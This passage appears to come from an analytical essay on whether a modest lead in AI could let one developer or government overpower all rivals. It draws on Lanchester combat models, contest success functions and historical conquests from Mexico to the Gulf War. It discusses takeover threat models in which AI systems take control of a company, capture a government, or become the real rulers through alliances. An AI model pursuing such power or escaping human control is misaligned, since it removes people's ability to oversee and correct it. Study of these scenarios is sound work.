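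Institutions can also slow the adoption of software. According to Dotterrer, officers in a US Army programme to train AI specialists had worse promotion prospects than their peers because their studies and technical posts made them miss the usual career steps. AI cannot fix that unless the army changes its promotion rules. By contrast, Dotterrer thinks China's close links between civilian industry and the military are designed to get commercial products into military use faster. B's country could therefore have worse AI and still be the first to use AI widely.

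### A company or a state

Armies, test ranges and weapons factories mostly serve governments, so a government can turn a technical lead into usable power much faster than a company can. Christiano and Kokotajlo disagreed about how much this matters. Christiano accepted that a major power could pull ahead of the others technologically and "eventually be able to win a war handily", and he expected this to take less time if economic and technological progress accelerated. But he doubted that a single company could do the same.

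His objection was again about size. A project with more computing power than everyone else combined would already account for a large share of world spending, and would look more like a coalition of states than a company. A smaller project that hoarded its inventions would lose income to competitors that sold theirs. A project whose inventions made it vastly more productive than everyone else could become dominant just by selling products.

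Kokotajlo doubted that selling products would be enough, because a government would eventually tax or nationalise the company, or others would copy it. He suggested a government could also solve the funding problem by taxing a fast-growing economy and spending the money on a secret AI project. This makes the state the more likely leader. The two men's positions are closest on this point.

They still disagree about companies because Kokotajlo imagines a different route to power. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he pictures a corporation taking over the US government rather than fighting it, using lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery", all made more effective by AI. He usually assumes that AI systems the company built or bought have already taken control of the company.

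Capturing a government would give A an army and a tax base without building either. The small group that seizes power in Davidson's essay would likewise use obedient AI systems to run the state. Capture can turn a company's lead into a state's lead, but that lead is limited by the country's strength and isn't necessarily decisive. If A took control of the United States, it would still face China, Russia and every other armed state, and Christiano's question about major powers would apply again.

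It would also take time. A would have to win over or replace officials, and the security services might notice. Kokotajlo does not estimate how long this would take or how much better A's AI would have to be than the systems defending the government.

### One company outgrowing the world

In an appendix to the Forethought essay, Davidson considers whether one company could become larger than the rest of the world economy without capturing a government. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might get one by automating AI research before its rivals and then buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging its competitors. It would eventually control nearly all of the world's cognitive labour, adjusted for quality.

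The company would then need more than half of the world's physical capital, since thinking alone does not produce goods. Davidson puts the existing stock at about $400 trillion, far too much to buy. He generously assumes that the company acquires $1 trillion of it and has nine months left before another company catches up. If its capital doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion by the end of that period.

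To grow from $1 trillion to $400 trillion within A's six-month lead, its capital would have to double about every three weeks. At Davidson's original estimate of one doubling a year, it would reach only $1.4 trillion in that time, and reaching $400 trillion would take more than eight years. He later wrote that he now found faster doubling more plausible, because the company might first use a burst of software progress to develop AI well beyond human level. He still considers the whole scenario unlikely.

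The scenario also assumes a much larger lead than A's. If A and B were the only developers and A's AI did three times as much useful work as B's, A would control 75% of their combined cognitive labour. B could hire out the other 25% to everyone A was trying to outgrow.

Unlike a country, a company has a single management, so it can more easily refuse sales that would spread its technology. But its government would have strong security reasons to intervene, since its factories could also make weapons.

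### How governments can restrain a leading developer

A company that wanted to grow this quickly would need chips, electricity, land and construction workers, all of which some government could control. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips since October 2022. In December 2025 it allowed the chip company Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, which shows that a government can narrow a lead as well as protect it. Governments can also withhold permits, enforce competition law and use their purchasing power. With its thirty-day directive, the Pentagon can direct AI towards military use without owning the companies that make it.

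Taking over a developer outright is legally harder, at least in the United States. Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that he had no authority to do so without authorization from Congress. Patell and Guest point out that the government can buy what it needs, which suggests that it would often have an easier option.

Governments also need time to act. If A's lead lasts six months and a new law takes a year, the government has to rely on powers that officials already hold, such as export licences and contracts. It must also notice what A is doing, which is harder if A keeps its best models for internal use. And if ministries and armed forces come to depend on A's systems, as Davidson's company would try to ensure, switching off those systems may hurt the government more than it hurts A.

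## How a ratio of strength translates into victory

Suppose developer A's government turns its lead in AI into three times the usable power of B's government. The sceptic's fourth premise is that such a ratio is not enough to overpower all rivals. Whether that is true depends on how strength turns into results. The stronger side in a war might always win, however small its advantage. Or war might work more like a lottery, in which each side's chance of winning equals its share of their combined power, so A's government would still lose to B's a quarter of the time.

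### Lanchester's laws of combat

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published equations for two forces that gradually destroy each other. *Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) shows that the equations' results depend on how the forces fight. Let x and y be the numbers of units that A and B have left, and let a and b be their effectiveness, or how quickly one unit destroys enemy units.

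Artillery that fires blindly into an area hits more when the area contains more targets. Each side's losses then depend on both numbers:

A's losses per hour = b × x × y

B's losses per hour = a × x × y

Dividing one equation by the other cancels x and y, so A loses b/a units for each unit that B loses. If A's units are three times as effective as B's, A loses one unit for every three that B loses. With equal numbers, A destroys B's whole force and loses a third of its own. B would need three times as many units as A to match its strength. This is Lanchester's linear law, in which fighting strength is effectiveness times numbers. It also describes hand-to-hand combat, where each soldier can fight only one opponent at a time.

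With aimed fire, every gun picks a target and moves to the next one as soon as it has destroyed the first. Losses then depend only on how many guns the enemy has:

A's losses per hour = b × y

B's losses per hour = a × x

Dividing and integrating these equations shows that ax² − by² stays constant during the battle. If a is 3, b is 1 and both forces start at 1, the constant is 2. When B has nothing left, 3x² must still equal 2, so x is 0.82 and A has lost only 18% of its force. A loses less than under the linear law because B's fire weakens as B loses units. Strength is now effectiveness times the square of the number of units, which gives the square law its name. B can match A's strength with only 1.73 times as many units, since 1.73 squared is about 3.

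The table shows A's losses when it destroys one of B's forces. The top row uses the earlier example in which only a tenth of A's units have AI.

| A's advantage | A's losses, linear law | A's losses, square law |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times the effectiveness | 91% | 70% |
| 3 times the effectiveness | 33% | 18% |
| 3 times the numbers | 33% | 6% |

Under the square law, AI adds more strength by increasing the number of weapons than by improving each weapon by the same factor. Software that makes each of A's drones three times as effective triples A's strength, while software that lets A's factories build three times as many drones multiplies it by nine. "Three times the usable power" is therefore ambiguous unless we know how the two forces would fight. MacKay criticises a common shortcut in which planners count each tank as, say, 30 soldiers and then apply the square law to the total. This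 squares the tanks' quality as well as their number.

Larger numbers also help B only if all its units can fire. In a variant of the model, MacKay has a small, very effective force face a huge one. The small force has targets everywhere, but most of its opponents can't find anything to shoot at. The early stages are then closer to the linear law, and 1.73 times A's numbers would no longer be enough for B.

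### Contest success functions

In Lanchester's equations the stronger side always wins. Economists usually leave room for luck by using a contest success function, a formula that turns the two sides' efforts into chances of winning. Gordon Tullock made the most common version popular in 1980 through his work on lobbying, and the economist Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, discussed how it applies to war. For a strength ratio s, the stronger side's chance is

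chance of winning = s^m / (s^m + 1)

where m is the decisiveness parameter, which measures how strongly superior force affects the outcome.

| Strength ratio | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 51% | 52% | 55% | 59% |
| 3 | 63% | 75% | 90% | 98.8% |
| 10 | 76% | 91% | 99% | 99.99% |

A threefold lead can mean anything from slightly favourable odds to near certainty. If m is 4, increasing the lead from threefold to tenfold adds only about one percentage point to the leader's chance of winning, so a cap of three would hardly protect B.

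As m grows without limit, the stronger side becomes certain to win, however small its advantage. Hirshleifer therefore treats Lanchester's equations as an extreme case of this formula. Hwang (2009) thinks in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation* that this treatment can be misleading, because the equations approximate a process that involves chance. The approximation is good for large armies of clearly unequal strength and worse for small or evenly matched ones.

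Hirshleifer notes that the result can stand for a share of the prize instead of a chance of winning all of it. The difference matters for whether A gains a decisive strategic advantage. Some governments might gamble on a 75% chance of total victory, but if A is certain to get 75% of the disputed territory, B survives as a rival.

### What makes a contest decisive

The more luck affects the outcome, the lower m is. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, describe a way to derive the formula in which each side's performance is its effort multiplied by a random factor. If these factors vary widely, they can easily outweigh a threefold advantage in effort, and m is low. When m is close to zero, the two sides have almost equal chances of winning.

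A stronger side can be more likely to win a long war than a single battle, because luck averages out. Häfner (2012), in *Clausewitz on Auctions*, models war as a tug-of-war made up of many battles, and finds that this structure helps to justify Tullock's formula. In a simplified version, A wins each battle with a probability of 75%, and a side wins the war once it is n battles ahead. A's odds of winning the war are then 3^n to 1, the same as in Tullock's formula with m equal to n. A's chance of winning rises from 75% when one battle settles the war to 98.8% when a side has to get four battles ahead.

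The simplified version assumes that A remains three times as strong throughout. A long war averages out luck, but it also gives B time to copy A's technology, which may erode the lead. A six-month lead therefore favours A most if A can fight many separate engagements within those months.

Defenders often have an advantage. Jia and Skaperdas (2011), in *Technologies of Conflict*, allow for this by giving each side's strength a weight. If the defender's weight is three times the attacker's, A's chance against B becomes 3^m / (3^m + 3), which is 50% for m = 1, 75% for m = 2 and 96% for m = 4. This advantage therefore cancels A's threefold lead when luck matters a lot (m = 1), but makes little difference in a very decisive contest (m = 4).

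### When the difference matters more than the ratio

Hirshleifer's main contribution was a rival formula that depends on the difference between the two sides' strengths:

A's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × difference))

Here k plays the same role as m. If k is 0.02, a force of 30 has a 60% chance of beating a force of 10, while a force of 300 has a 98% chance of beating a force of 100, even though the ratio is three to one in both cases.

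If this formula is right, a cap on the ratio does not cap A's chance of winning. A could stay three times as strong as B while both sides built more weapons, and A's chance of winning would rise towards certainty as the difference in strength grew. The sceptic's argument relies on ratios, so the sceptic needs a reason to think that the chance of winning a war depends on the ratio of strength rather than the difference.

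The difference formula, which bases the chance of victory on the difference between two forces' strengths, is hard to believe for very large forces. Hwang points out that it treats 1,001 fighters against 1,000 like two against one. But he also questions the ratio formula, which treats 2,000 against 1,000 like two against one because the ratio is the same, although a large force might make better use of the same proportional advantage. He proposes a more general function that includes both formulas as limiting cases.

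Hirshleifer thinks the ratio formula suits a uniform battlefield, full information and weapons that never lose effectiveness. In his view, the difference formula is better where the loser has places to hide, information is poor, and the winner gets tired or distracted. Under those conditions, even a side that makes no effort keeps something, because a conqueror has to find and extract what it wants.

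Surrender can therefore make sense. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100, and k is 0.04. The first side commits about 66 units of effort and gets 93% of the prize, while the second commits none and gets 7%. A might similarly gain nearly everything without a fight if B cared much less about the outcome. The result disappears when both sides value the prize about equally, and B's government would presumably care a great deal about its own survival.

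### Thresholds

Sometimes superiority achieves nothing until it passes a threshold. Suppose side A fires 30 missiles in a salvo, side B fires 10, and each side can shoot down 30. No missile gets through, so A gains nothing from its threefold advantage. If each side can shoot down only 10, then 20 of A's missiles get through and none of B's do. Nuclear weapons create the most important threshold of this kind, since a few surviving warheads may be enough to deter an attack.

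Contest success functions can include a threshold by allowing a draw. In a version that Jia and Skaperdas describe, a side wins only if it outperforms its opponent by a sufficient margin. The table shows A's chance of winning for different required margins when A has three times B's strength.

| Decisiveness | Any margin | Twice as well | Ten times as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 1 | 75% | 60% | 23% |
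| m = 2 | 90% | 69% | 8% |
| m = 4 | 98.8% | 84% | 0.8% |

A highly decisive contest leaves little room for luck, so high decisiveness helps A if its lead exceeds the threshold for victory and hurts A otherwise. A side that is three times as strong as its rival, for example, needs luck to perform ten times as well. The sceptic's case is therefore strongest where victory requires a margin well above the cap.

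### Repeated contests and coalitions

Winning one contest may also make the next one easier to win. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) applies Tullock's formula to contests in which the winner takes the resources of both sides. If A has three units and B has one, A can expect to hold 4 × 75% = 3 units after a fight with m = 1, which is what it started with. With m = 2 it can expect 3.6 units, and with m = 0.5 only about 2.5. Repeated fighting therefore favours the richer side when m is above one and the poorer side when m is below one.

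Hirshleifer's *The Macrotechnology of Conflict* (2000) concludes that one side is likely to become dominant in the long run unless decisiveness is fairly low. Hirshleifer's earlier *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995) finds that independent rivals can keep coexisting without a ruler only if fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns and each rival's income stays above the minimum it needs to survive.

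The stronger side's odds of winning change if its weaker rivals unite. In the earlier example, A faced five rivals, each a third as strong as A. A could fight them one at a time and take each loser's resources, all six could fight for themselves in a single contest, or the five could combine against A.

| Decisiveness | A fights them one by one | All six fight for themselves | Five unite against A |
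|---|---|---|---|
| m = 0.5 | 15% | 26% | 44% |
| m = 1 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| m = 2 | 78% | 64% | 26% |
| m = 4 | 98% | 94% | 11% |

At high decisiveness, the outcome depends almost entirely on whether the rivals unite. With a threefold lead, A could defeat all five one at a time but would probably lose to their alliance. The sceptic's point that the rivals' strength adds up is therefore correct only if they fight together.

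Under Lanchester's square law, an attacker also gains by dividing its enemies. In MacKay's example, one force has three times the effectiveness and its enemy has twice the numbers. If the larger force fights all at once, it wins, because its strength is four against three. If the more effective force can fight the two halves separately, it destroys both and keeps 58% of its own units. By the same calculation, with a threefold advantage in effectiveness, A would lose to two allied rivals but could defeat them one at a time. A third rival and what was left of A's force would then destroy each other. If A's threefold advantage were in numbers instead, it could defeat all five rivals in turn and keep two-thirds of its force, although any four of them together would beat it.

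Rivals have reasons to unite against a leader. Hwang models political alliances among four social classes and finds that the others may exclude the strongest class when economic conflicts grow sharper, leaving it worse off. But alliances lose some of their strength. Jia and colleagues cite experiments in which people contributed less when competing as a group than when competing alone, since each could rely on the others. If each of the five rivals committed only half its strength, A would face 2.5 units instead of 5, and its chance of winning at m = 4 would rise from 11% to 67%.

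Rivals who act separately may not resist at all. Ewerhart and Sun, in *The n-player Hirshleifer contest*, study the difference formula with many contestants and find that at most one makes any effort unless luck has little effect on the outcome.

### Tests on real battles

The square law closely fits the 1945 battle of Iwo Jima, as J. H. Engel first showed in 1954. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) cites a recent re-analysis in which the law accounts for 99% of the variation in the data. But the linear law accounts for 90%, so a good fit does little to show which law is right. Iwo Jima was also an unusually simple case, because the Japanese garrison could neither retreat nor receive reinforcements.

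Neither law describes the much larger battle of Kursk in 1943. Researchers divided the battle into phases and weighted the types of weapons differently, but found no statistically significant relationship. The two sides' effectiveness seems to have changed from day to day as they used the terrain and adapted their tactics. MacKay considers such failures unsurprising, because few battles consist of constant, indiscriminate killing, and accurate daily records of those that do are rare.

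Other researchers fitted the exponents to data, and the results varied enormously between battles. D. S. Hartley's analysis of a range of battles implies that strength rises with numbers to the power 0.7, well below the square law's 2. With equal numbers and three times the effectiveness, A would lose 44% of its force while destroying B's. But B would need 4.8 times A's numbers to draw level, so five allied rivals would be only slightly stronger than A. If Hartley's figure is roughly right, the square law overstates how easily weaker rivals can make up for inferior technology with numbers.

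Attackers' casualties contradict the square law even more directly. *Using the Fractal Attrition Equation to Construct a Metamodel* discusses historical land battles in which these casualties rose in proportion to the ratio of attackers to defenders raised to the power 0.685. An attacker with three times the defender's numbers would therefore suffer about 2.1 times as many casualties as one with equal numbers, whereas the square law predicts far fewer. This may be partly because commanders send larger forces against stronger positions, which would make superior numbers look less useful than they are.

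The decisiveness of wars is even harder to measure. Jia and Skaperdas describe a data set of major battles from 1600 to 1989, but most of them lasted a day or less, and m may be quite different for a whole war. Researchers also cannot observe effort directly, so they usually count soldiers, which leaves out morale, intelligence and supplies. Effort affects the outcome, but the way a contest is going can also affect effort. When Jia tested contest functions on basketball, he left out games in which one team led by 20 points or more after three quarters, because coaches then often rest their best players. The same problem arises in war when generals reinforce a failing attack.

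Tactics can matter more than numbers or technology. Hwang cites the former army colonel Trevor Dupuy, who studied 81 engagements between German and Allied forces in 1943 and 1944 and found that the Germans consistently fought more effectively, though Germany still lost the war. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argues that how armies use their forces can make numerical superiority almost irrelevant. Better AI might improve tactics as well as weapons, and A's advantage in battle could then exceed its advantage on any technical test.

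Lanchester's equations also hold each side's effectiveness constant until one force is gone, but a war between A's and B's governments could last through several generations of AI. If B copied A's software halfway through, A would lose its advantage in quality and have to win the rest of the war with whatever numerical advantage it had already gained.

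## Conquests and battles won with a small technical edge

Small forces have sometimes beaten much larger ones without a huge technological advantage, and people who think a modest lead could be decisive often cite the Spanish conquests in the Americas. When readers discussed Grace's summary of Bostrom's chapter, one offered these conquests as an example of a decisive strategic advantage, because a few hundred men had twice defeated empires of millions. Another replied that the Spaniards had relied on taking rulers hostage and on diseases they had brought by accident, so it was not clear that they had such an advantage.

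Kokotajlo wrote an essay on the conquests of Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean. He concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer large parts of the world with technology and cunning that are "better but not that much better" than its opponents'. He adds that he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI, though he finds them suggestive.

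### Mexico

Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon, according to Kokotajlo. *Spanish Conquest in the New World*, from the textbook publisher Macmillan, lists 600 men, 16 horses and ten cannon. The Aztec Empire had several million people, more than 200,000 of them in its island capital, Tenochtitlán.

The Spaniards had clearly better weapons. According to Macmillan's *Visualizing History*, Mexican weapons of wood and stone tended to bounce off Spanish armour, while Spanish swords cut through shields of hide and feathers. Douglas Daniel, who studied both sides' tactics, considers Spanish infantry tactics and cavalry critical to the outcome. In an article on the website Hall of Maat, the historian Camilla Townsend argues that the Mexicans immediately recognised the technology gap and understood that it mattered most.

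Kokotajlo doubts that weapons alone can explain Cortés's conquest of Mexico. He imagines Cortés giving all his equipment to 500 local warriors, training them to use it expertly and going home. The warriors would have known the country far better than Cortés did, but Kokotajlo doubts they would have conquered it.

Cortés also had allies. Many cities resented Aztec rule, and the city of Tlaxcala sheltered his men after they fled the capital with heavy losses. For the final assault in May 1521, Kokotajlo puts his force at about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. The Spaniards made up roughly 1% of their own side. Fighting beside 100,000 allies, 1,000 Spaniards would have added only 3% to the allies' strength if each was worth three local warriors, and would have doubled it if each was worth a hundred.

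The historian Fernando Cervantes told Mexico News Daily that the Europeans could not have conquered Mexico or Peru with their own resources. Many indigenous communities wanted Spanish help against existing enemies. Cervantes also credits Cortés with noticing that Tenochtitlán depended on imported supplies, which let him starve the city.

Historians disagree more about disease. Macmillan's *Making Historical Arguments* considers European viruses at least as significant as military technology. Kokotajlo gives them less weight, because smallpox arrived after Cortés had held the emperor hostage and escaped the city, and it killed his native allies too. He suggests it may have mattered more after the victory, when the Spaniards broke their treaties and made those allies their subjects. Spain then ruled Mexico for three centuries, and disease may help explain why, even if it didn't decide the siege.

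### Peru

Pizarro had 168 soldiers when he reached the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires* puts the emperor's army nearby at about 40,000 men, or roughly 240 for every Spaniard. To match that army, each Spaniard would have had to be about 240 times as effective as an Inca soldier under Lanchester's linear law, or about 57,000 times under his square law, so a threefold advantage would have been far too small.

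Pizarro avoided that battle. He promised to come in peace, ambushed Atahualpa at their meeting and took him hostage. The rest of the Inca army held back, probably because its soldiers feared for the emperor's life and did not understand the Spanish weapons. For months, Pizarro gave orders to the empire through its captive ruler.

His timing was also lucky. An epidemic, probably smallpox that had spread overland from Spanish settlements further north, had killed the previous emperor and his heir. Two surviving sons then fought a civil war, which Atahualpa had just won. After executing him in 1533, the Spaniards found allies among his opponents and captured the capital, Cuzco.

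Keeping Peru took much longer. Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet ruler, rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but could not retake Cuzco. The Spaniards also fought one another. They did not fully control the region until 1572, 40 years after Pizarro's arrival.

The epidemic weakens Peru as a precedent, but it is hard to know by how much. If power falls in proportion to population, an empire 10,000 times as strong as its invaders would still be 1,000 times as strong after losing 90% of its people. But a society that loses most of its leaders, farmers and soldiers within a few years may lose far more than 90% of its ability to organise a defence.

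### The Portuguese in the Indian Ocean

Albuquerque had no help from disease, and his enemies had gunpowder. Kokotajlo says that Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers and that in several battles the other side had more cannon. Albuquerque had a narrower aim than Cortés or Pizarro, which was to hold the ports that controlled the region's trade. He took Goa in 1510, Melaka in 1511 and Hormuz in 1515.

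De Jesus (2021) explains in *Reassessing Portuguese military superiority in Asia in the sixteenth century* that Portugal's technical advantage was mostly at sea. The Portuguese built ships that could carry heavy guns and fire them from the side. Few Asian states had comparable navies, and some Asian ships had no iron nails to hold them together under fire. In 1509 the Portuguese fleet used its guns to defeat an Egyptian fleet off Diu, in western India.

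Portugal's most famous victories on land look less extraordinary once historians correct the numbers. Some Portuguese chroniclers claimed that 100 of their countrymen defended the port of Cochin against 80,000 attackers in 1504, a ratio of 800 to 1. De Jesus estimates that there were about 130 Portuguese and at most 5,000 attackers, which is less than 40 to 1, without counting the local army that fought on the Portuguese side. The defenders also forced the attackers to cross rivers and swamps at a few narrow points, so most of the attacking army could not fight at any one time.

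Albuquerque used good tactics as well as good guns. When he tried to recapture a fort near Goa in 1512, his ships' cannon failed against its walls, and the defenders had cannon of their own. He won in the fields outside with trained formations of pikemen and gunners, which he had copied from Portuguese veterans of wars in Italy.

The Portuguese also lost battles. Albuquerque failed to take Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, in 1513. In 1522 a Chinese fleet badly defeated a Portuguese one, using copies of captured Portuguese cannon. In 1546 a Portuguese official complained that smugglers had sold cannon to the kingdoms around Cochin. He counted more than 130, all bearing the Portuguese coat of arms.

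The next year, the Portuguese governor João de Castro landed about 1,800 men near Broach, where the sultan of Gujarat had about 5,000, with cavalry, field guns and war elephants. Castro advanced, realised that the retreating Gujaratis were drawing him away from his boats, and turned back. The Gujaratis didn't follow him to the river. Both sides knew that the Portuguese advantage depended on their ships. To make up for the Gujaratis' numbers in open country, Castro's men would have needed to be 2.8 times as effective under Lanchester's linear law and 7.7 times under the square law. A threefold advantage might therefore have been just enough or far too little, depending on which law applied.

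De Jesus finds clear Portuguese superiority only in the first decades after 1498, and mainly at sea. By the 1540s, Gujarat's forces were about equal to Portugal's on land. Portugal still kept Goa until 1961, because holding ports required much less than ruling India. Portugal had local allies and could put pressure on its neighbours through trade. The Sultanate of Bijapur, for example, needed the sulphur and horses that the Portuguese imported from the Persian Gulf.

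### Gunpowder competition or local allies

Historians also disagree about what made the wider European expansion possible. Europe has about 8% of the world's land, but Europeans conquered or colonised more than 80% of the world between 1492 and 1914, according to Caltech's *Why Did Western Europe Dominate the Globe?*. Philip Hoffman, an economic historian at Caltech, thinks neither disease nor access to gunpowder is enough to explain this, according to a review in H-France. The Chinese invented gunpowder, and armies across Europe and Asia knew how to use it.

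Hoffman's own explanation is a tournament model, related to the contest functions that economists use for war. European rulers fought one another constantly, and spending more on war improved their chances of winning. The more they fought with gunpowder weapons, the more they learned about improving them. In *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?* he argues that political incentives and military conditions kept the rest of Eurasia from doing the same. China, for instance, often fought mounted nomads, and early guns were of little use against them. He told Caltech Magazine that gunpowder "allows a small number of people to exercise a lot of influence", which made it valuable for conquest far from home.

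The political scientist Jason Sharman denies that Europeans had a general military advantage before they industrialised. In *Myths of military revolution* he points out that the new tactics and powerful states that supposedly made European armies superior at home were missing from their expeditions overseas. He thinks Europeans expanded by finding local allies and, above all, by deferring to powerful Asian and African rulers. As a StrategyPage review of his book notes, Europeans created large land empires in this period only in the Americas, where disease was more decisive than military superiority. Meanwhile, the Ottomans, the Mughals and the Chinese were building enormous empires.

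Hoffman and Sharman partly answer different questions. Hoffman explains why Europeans led in gunpowder technology by the 1700s, and Sharman explains how they gained territory before that lead was large. By a widely repeated estimate, Europeans controlled about a third of the world's land in 1800, so they conquered most of the 80% that Hoffman cites after industrialisation had begun. The Portuguese record supports Sharman's account well on land but less well at sea, where better ships and guns did win battles.

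Hoffman's theory is also less encouraging for developer A than it first appears. The European lead grew over centuries, among several states that learned from one another. It let them defeat people outside that group, but none of them permanently conquered the others. Developer B competes directly with A and learns from it, so B is more like a rival European state than like the Incas.

### Omdurman

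By the late nineteenth century, the gap in firepower had become very large. At Omdurman in Sudan, on 2 September 1898, Herbert Kitchener led about 26,000 British, Egyptian and Sudanese soldiers against some 50,000 followers of the Khalifa, the ruler of an independent Islamic state. Many of the Khalifa's men had rifles, some captured from Egyptian armies in the 1880s, but most carried swords and spears. Kitchener's army had newer rifles, modern artillery, gunboats on the Nile and more than 40 Maxim machine guns, each able to fire about 500 rounds a minute.

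Kitchener's army lost 48 dead and about 380 wounded. Estimates for the Khalifa's army are around 11,000 dead and at least as many wounded, or about 230 deaths for each one on Kitchener's side. Under Lanchester's linear law, this result would make each of Kitchener's soldiers about 230 times as effective as each of the Khalifa's, and under the square law nearly 400 times, both far above a ratio of three.

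They also reflect the Khalifa's tactics. He sent his men across open ground in daylight, against a line of riflemen with gunboats behind them, and almost none reached it. Elsewhere in the battle, a British cavalry regiment of about 400 men charged what looked like a small group and rode into a much larger force hidden in a dry watercourse. The regiment lost 21 men within minutes, almost half of all the deaths on Kitchener's side. The Khalifa's army was much more dangerous when it hid and fought at close range.

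Better weapons had not been enough in 1883, when the same movement destroyed an Egyptian army of about 10,000 that had modern rifles, artillery and a British commander. Kitchener prepared more carefully. His campaign took more than two years, and his engineers built a railway across the desert to supply it.

The victory lasted. Egyptian army units under British command killed the Khalifa the following year, and Britain and Egypt governed Sudan until 1956. The Khalifa had no factories that could make machine guns and no powerful ally willing to supply them.

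### The Gulf War

In 1991, the United States and its partners drove Iraq out of Kuwait. *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle, 1996) reports that 795,000 Coalition troops defeated an army of hundreds of thousands and lost only 240 dead, fewer than one in 3,000. The Israeli loss rate in the 1967 war, also a quick and one-sided victory, was more than ten times as high. The most accurate published forecast of Coalition casualties was too high by a factor of three, and most were too high by more than a factor of ten.

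The battle of 73 Easting was especially one-sided. On 26 February, three troops of an American armoured cavalry regiment came upon a brigade of the Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force, during a sandstorm. One troop, with nine M1 tanks and 12 Bradleys (lighter armoured vehicles), hit 37 Iraqi tanks and 32 other armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. By the end of the battle, the Iraqis had lost 113 armoured vehicles and about 600 men. Iraqi fire had destroyed one Bradley and killed one American.

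Many people concluded that advanced technology had won the war almost by itself. The crew of an M1A1 tank could see heat through darkness and dust and hit a target with their first shot at 3,000 metres. Biddle contrasts this with older armoured forces, whose effective range was 500 to 1,000 metres in daylight. The newer tank therefore had only three to six times the range, but that advantage can be overwhelming if it lets one side shoot before the other can see it.

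Biddle thinks this explanation is incomplete. The US Marines mostly had tanks from the 1960s without the new sights, guns or armour, yet they lost fewer tanks than the army did. At the army's training centre in California, American units with M1A1s fought hundreds of mock battles against a skilled home team with simulated T-72s, the Soviet-designed tank that many of the Iraqis had. The home team almost always won.

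He also rejects the view that the Iraqis gave up. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing that preceded the ground war, and crews in at least 600 of them probably fought back. The Iraqis even counterattacked at 73 Easting. They were not always outnumbered either. At Medina Ridge, an American force destroyed an Iraqi brigade of about the same size, which was in prepared positions, without losing anyone.

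Biddle argues that Iraqi mistakes let the Americans make full use of their technology. The Republican Guard piled sand around its tanks instead of digging them in. The piles were visible from thousands of metres away, and American shells went straight through them. Iraqi observation posts also failed to warn the main force that the Americans were coming. After weeks of air attacks, many crews had left their tanks, and some mistook the first shots of the ground attack for another bombing and ran to their shelters. So the air attacks helped the Americans even where they had destroyed few tanks.

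Skill alone cannot explain the result either. Other armies had fought as badly as Iraq's but inflicted much heavier losses, because earlier attackers lacked weapons that could exploit every mistake so quickly.

### Refighting 73 Easting on a computer

Researchers had reconstructed the movements of every vehicle at 73 Easting, so they could rerun the battle, changing one condition at a time. The table shows American losses, out of nearly 70 armoured vehicles, in the runs that Biddle describes.

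| Iraqi mistakes | American advantages | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed tanks and no warning | All | 2 |
| No warning | All | 5 |
| Exposed tanks | All | About 2 |
| Neither | All | Almost 50 |
| Exposed tanks and no warning | No heat-detecting sights | 16 |
| Exposed tanks | No heat-detecting sights | 39 |
| Exposed tanks and no warning | Neither these sights nor control of the air | 40 |
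| Exposed tanks and no warning | All, but a badly spread-out advance | More than 25 |

With all their technology, the Americans needed the Iraqis to make only one of the two mistakes. If the Iraqis made neither, American losses rose about 25-fold, and Iraqi losses fell from 86 vehicles to about 30. The Americans' better sights did not help against tanks hidden below ground, because the Iraqis stayed hidden until the Americans were close enough for both sides to see each other.

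Biddle describes technology and skill as interacting, so that each has a greater effect when the other is present. Giving the Iraqis proper warning made almost no difference to American losses when the Americans had heat-detecting sights, but more than doubled those losses when they did not. The two do not literally multiply, since the warning would then have raised losses by the same factor with or without the sights. With better technology, the Americans needed fewer Iraqi mistakes to win with few losses.

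These results come from simulations of a single battle in flat desert, and Biddle acknowledges that simulation is not reality. He describes no run in which a skilled defender faced an attacker without the new technology, which would have best tested how much technology matters between equally skilled armies.

The Dupuy Institute describes a lasting disagreement between analysts who credit technology for the outcome of the Gulf War and those who credit training. According to Rochlin and Demchak, critics of high-technology warfare thought most of the campaign was more like a training exercise than a real contest. The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018) finds that Chinese military planners mostly drew lessons about technology and joint operations, and neglected the importance of skill.

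The Coalition achieved its immediate goal, but Saddam Hussein stayed in power until a second American-led invasion in 2003. The invaders took Baghdad in about three weeks, but American troops then spent years fighting insurgents. An overwhelming advantage in tank battles did not give the United States secure control of Iraq, a medium-sized country.

### How a modest edge can have large effects

Cortés and Pizarro gained the most when they used other people's strength. A's government might do the same. In the earlier example with a decisiveness of 2, A had a 26% chance against five united rivals, each a third as strong as A. If A persuades two of them to change sides, its side has five units of power against three, and its chance rises to 74% without any improvement in its own technology.

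Kokotajlo thinks AI systems could also come to power through alliances. He pictures people with AI advisers fighting people without them, rather than humans fighting robots, and thinks the advisers could end up as the real rulers. The AIs might need only better software for drones, missile defence, intelligence and propaganda, not new physical technology. He suspects the Spanish and Portuguese conquerors owed much of their cunning to experience. Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had been seizing African ports for generations. Their opponents had never met anyone who fought or negotiated like them.

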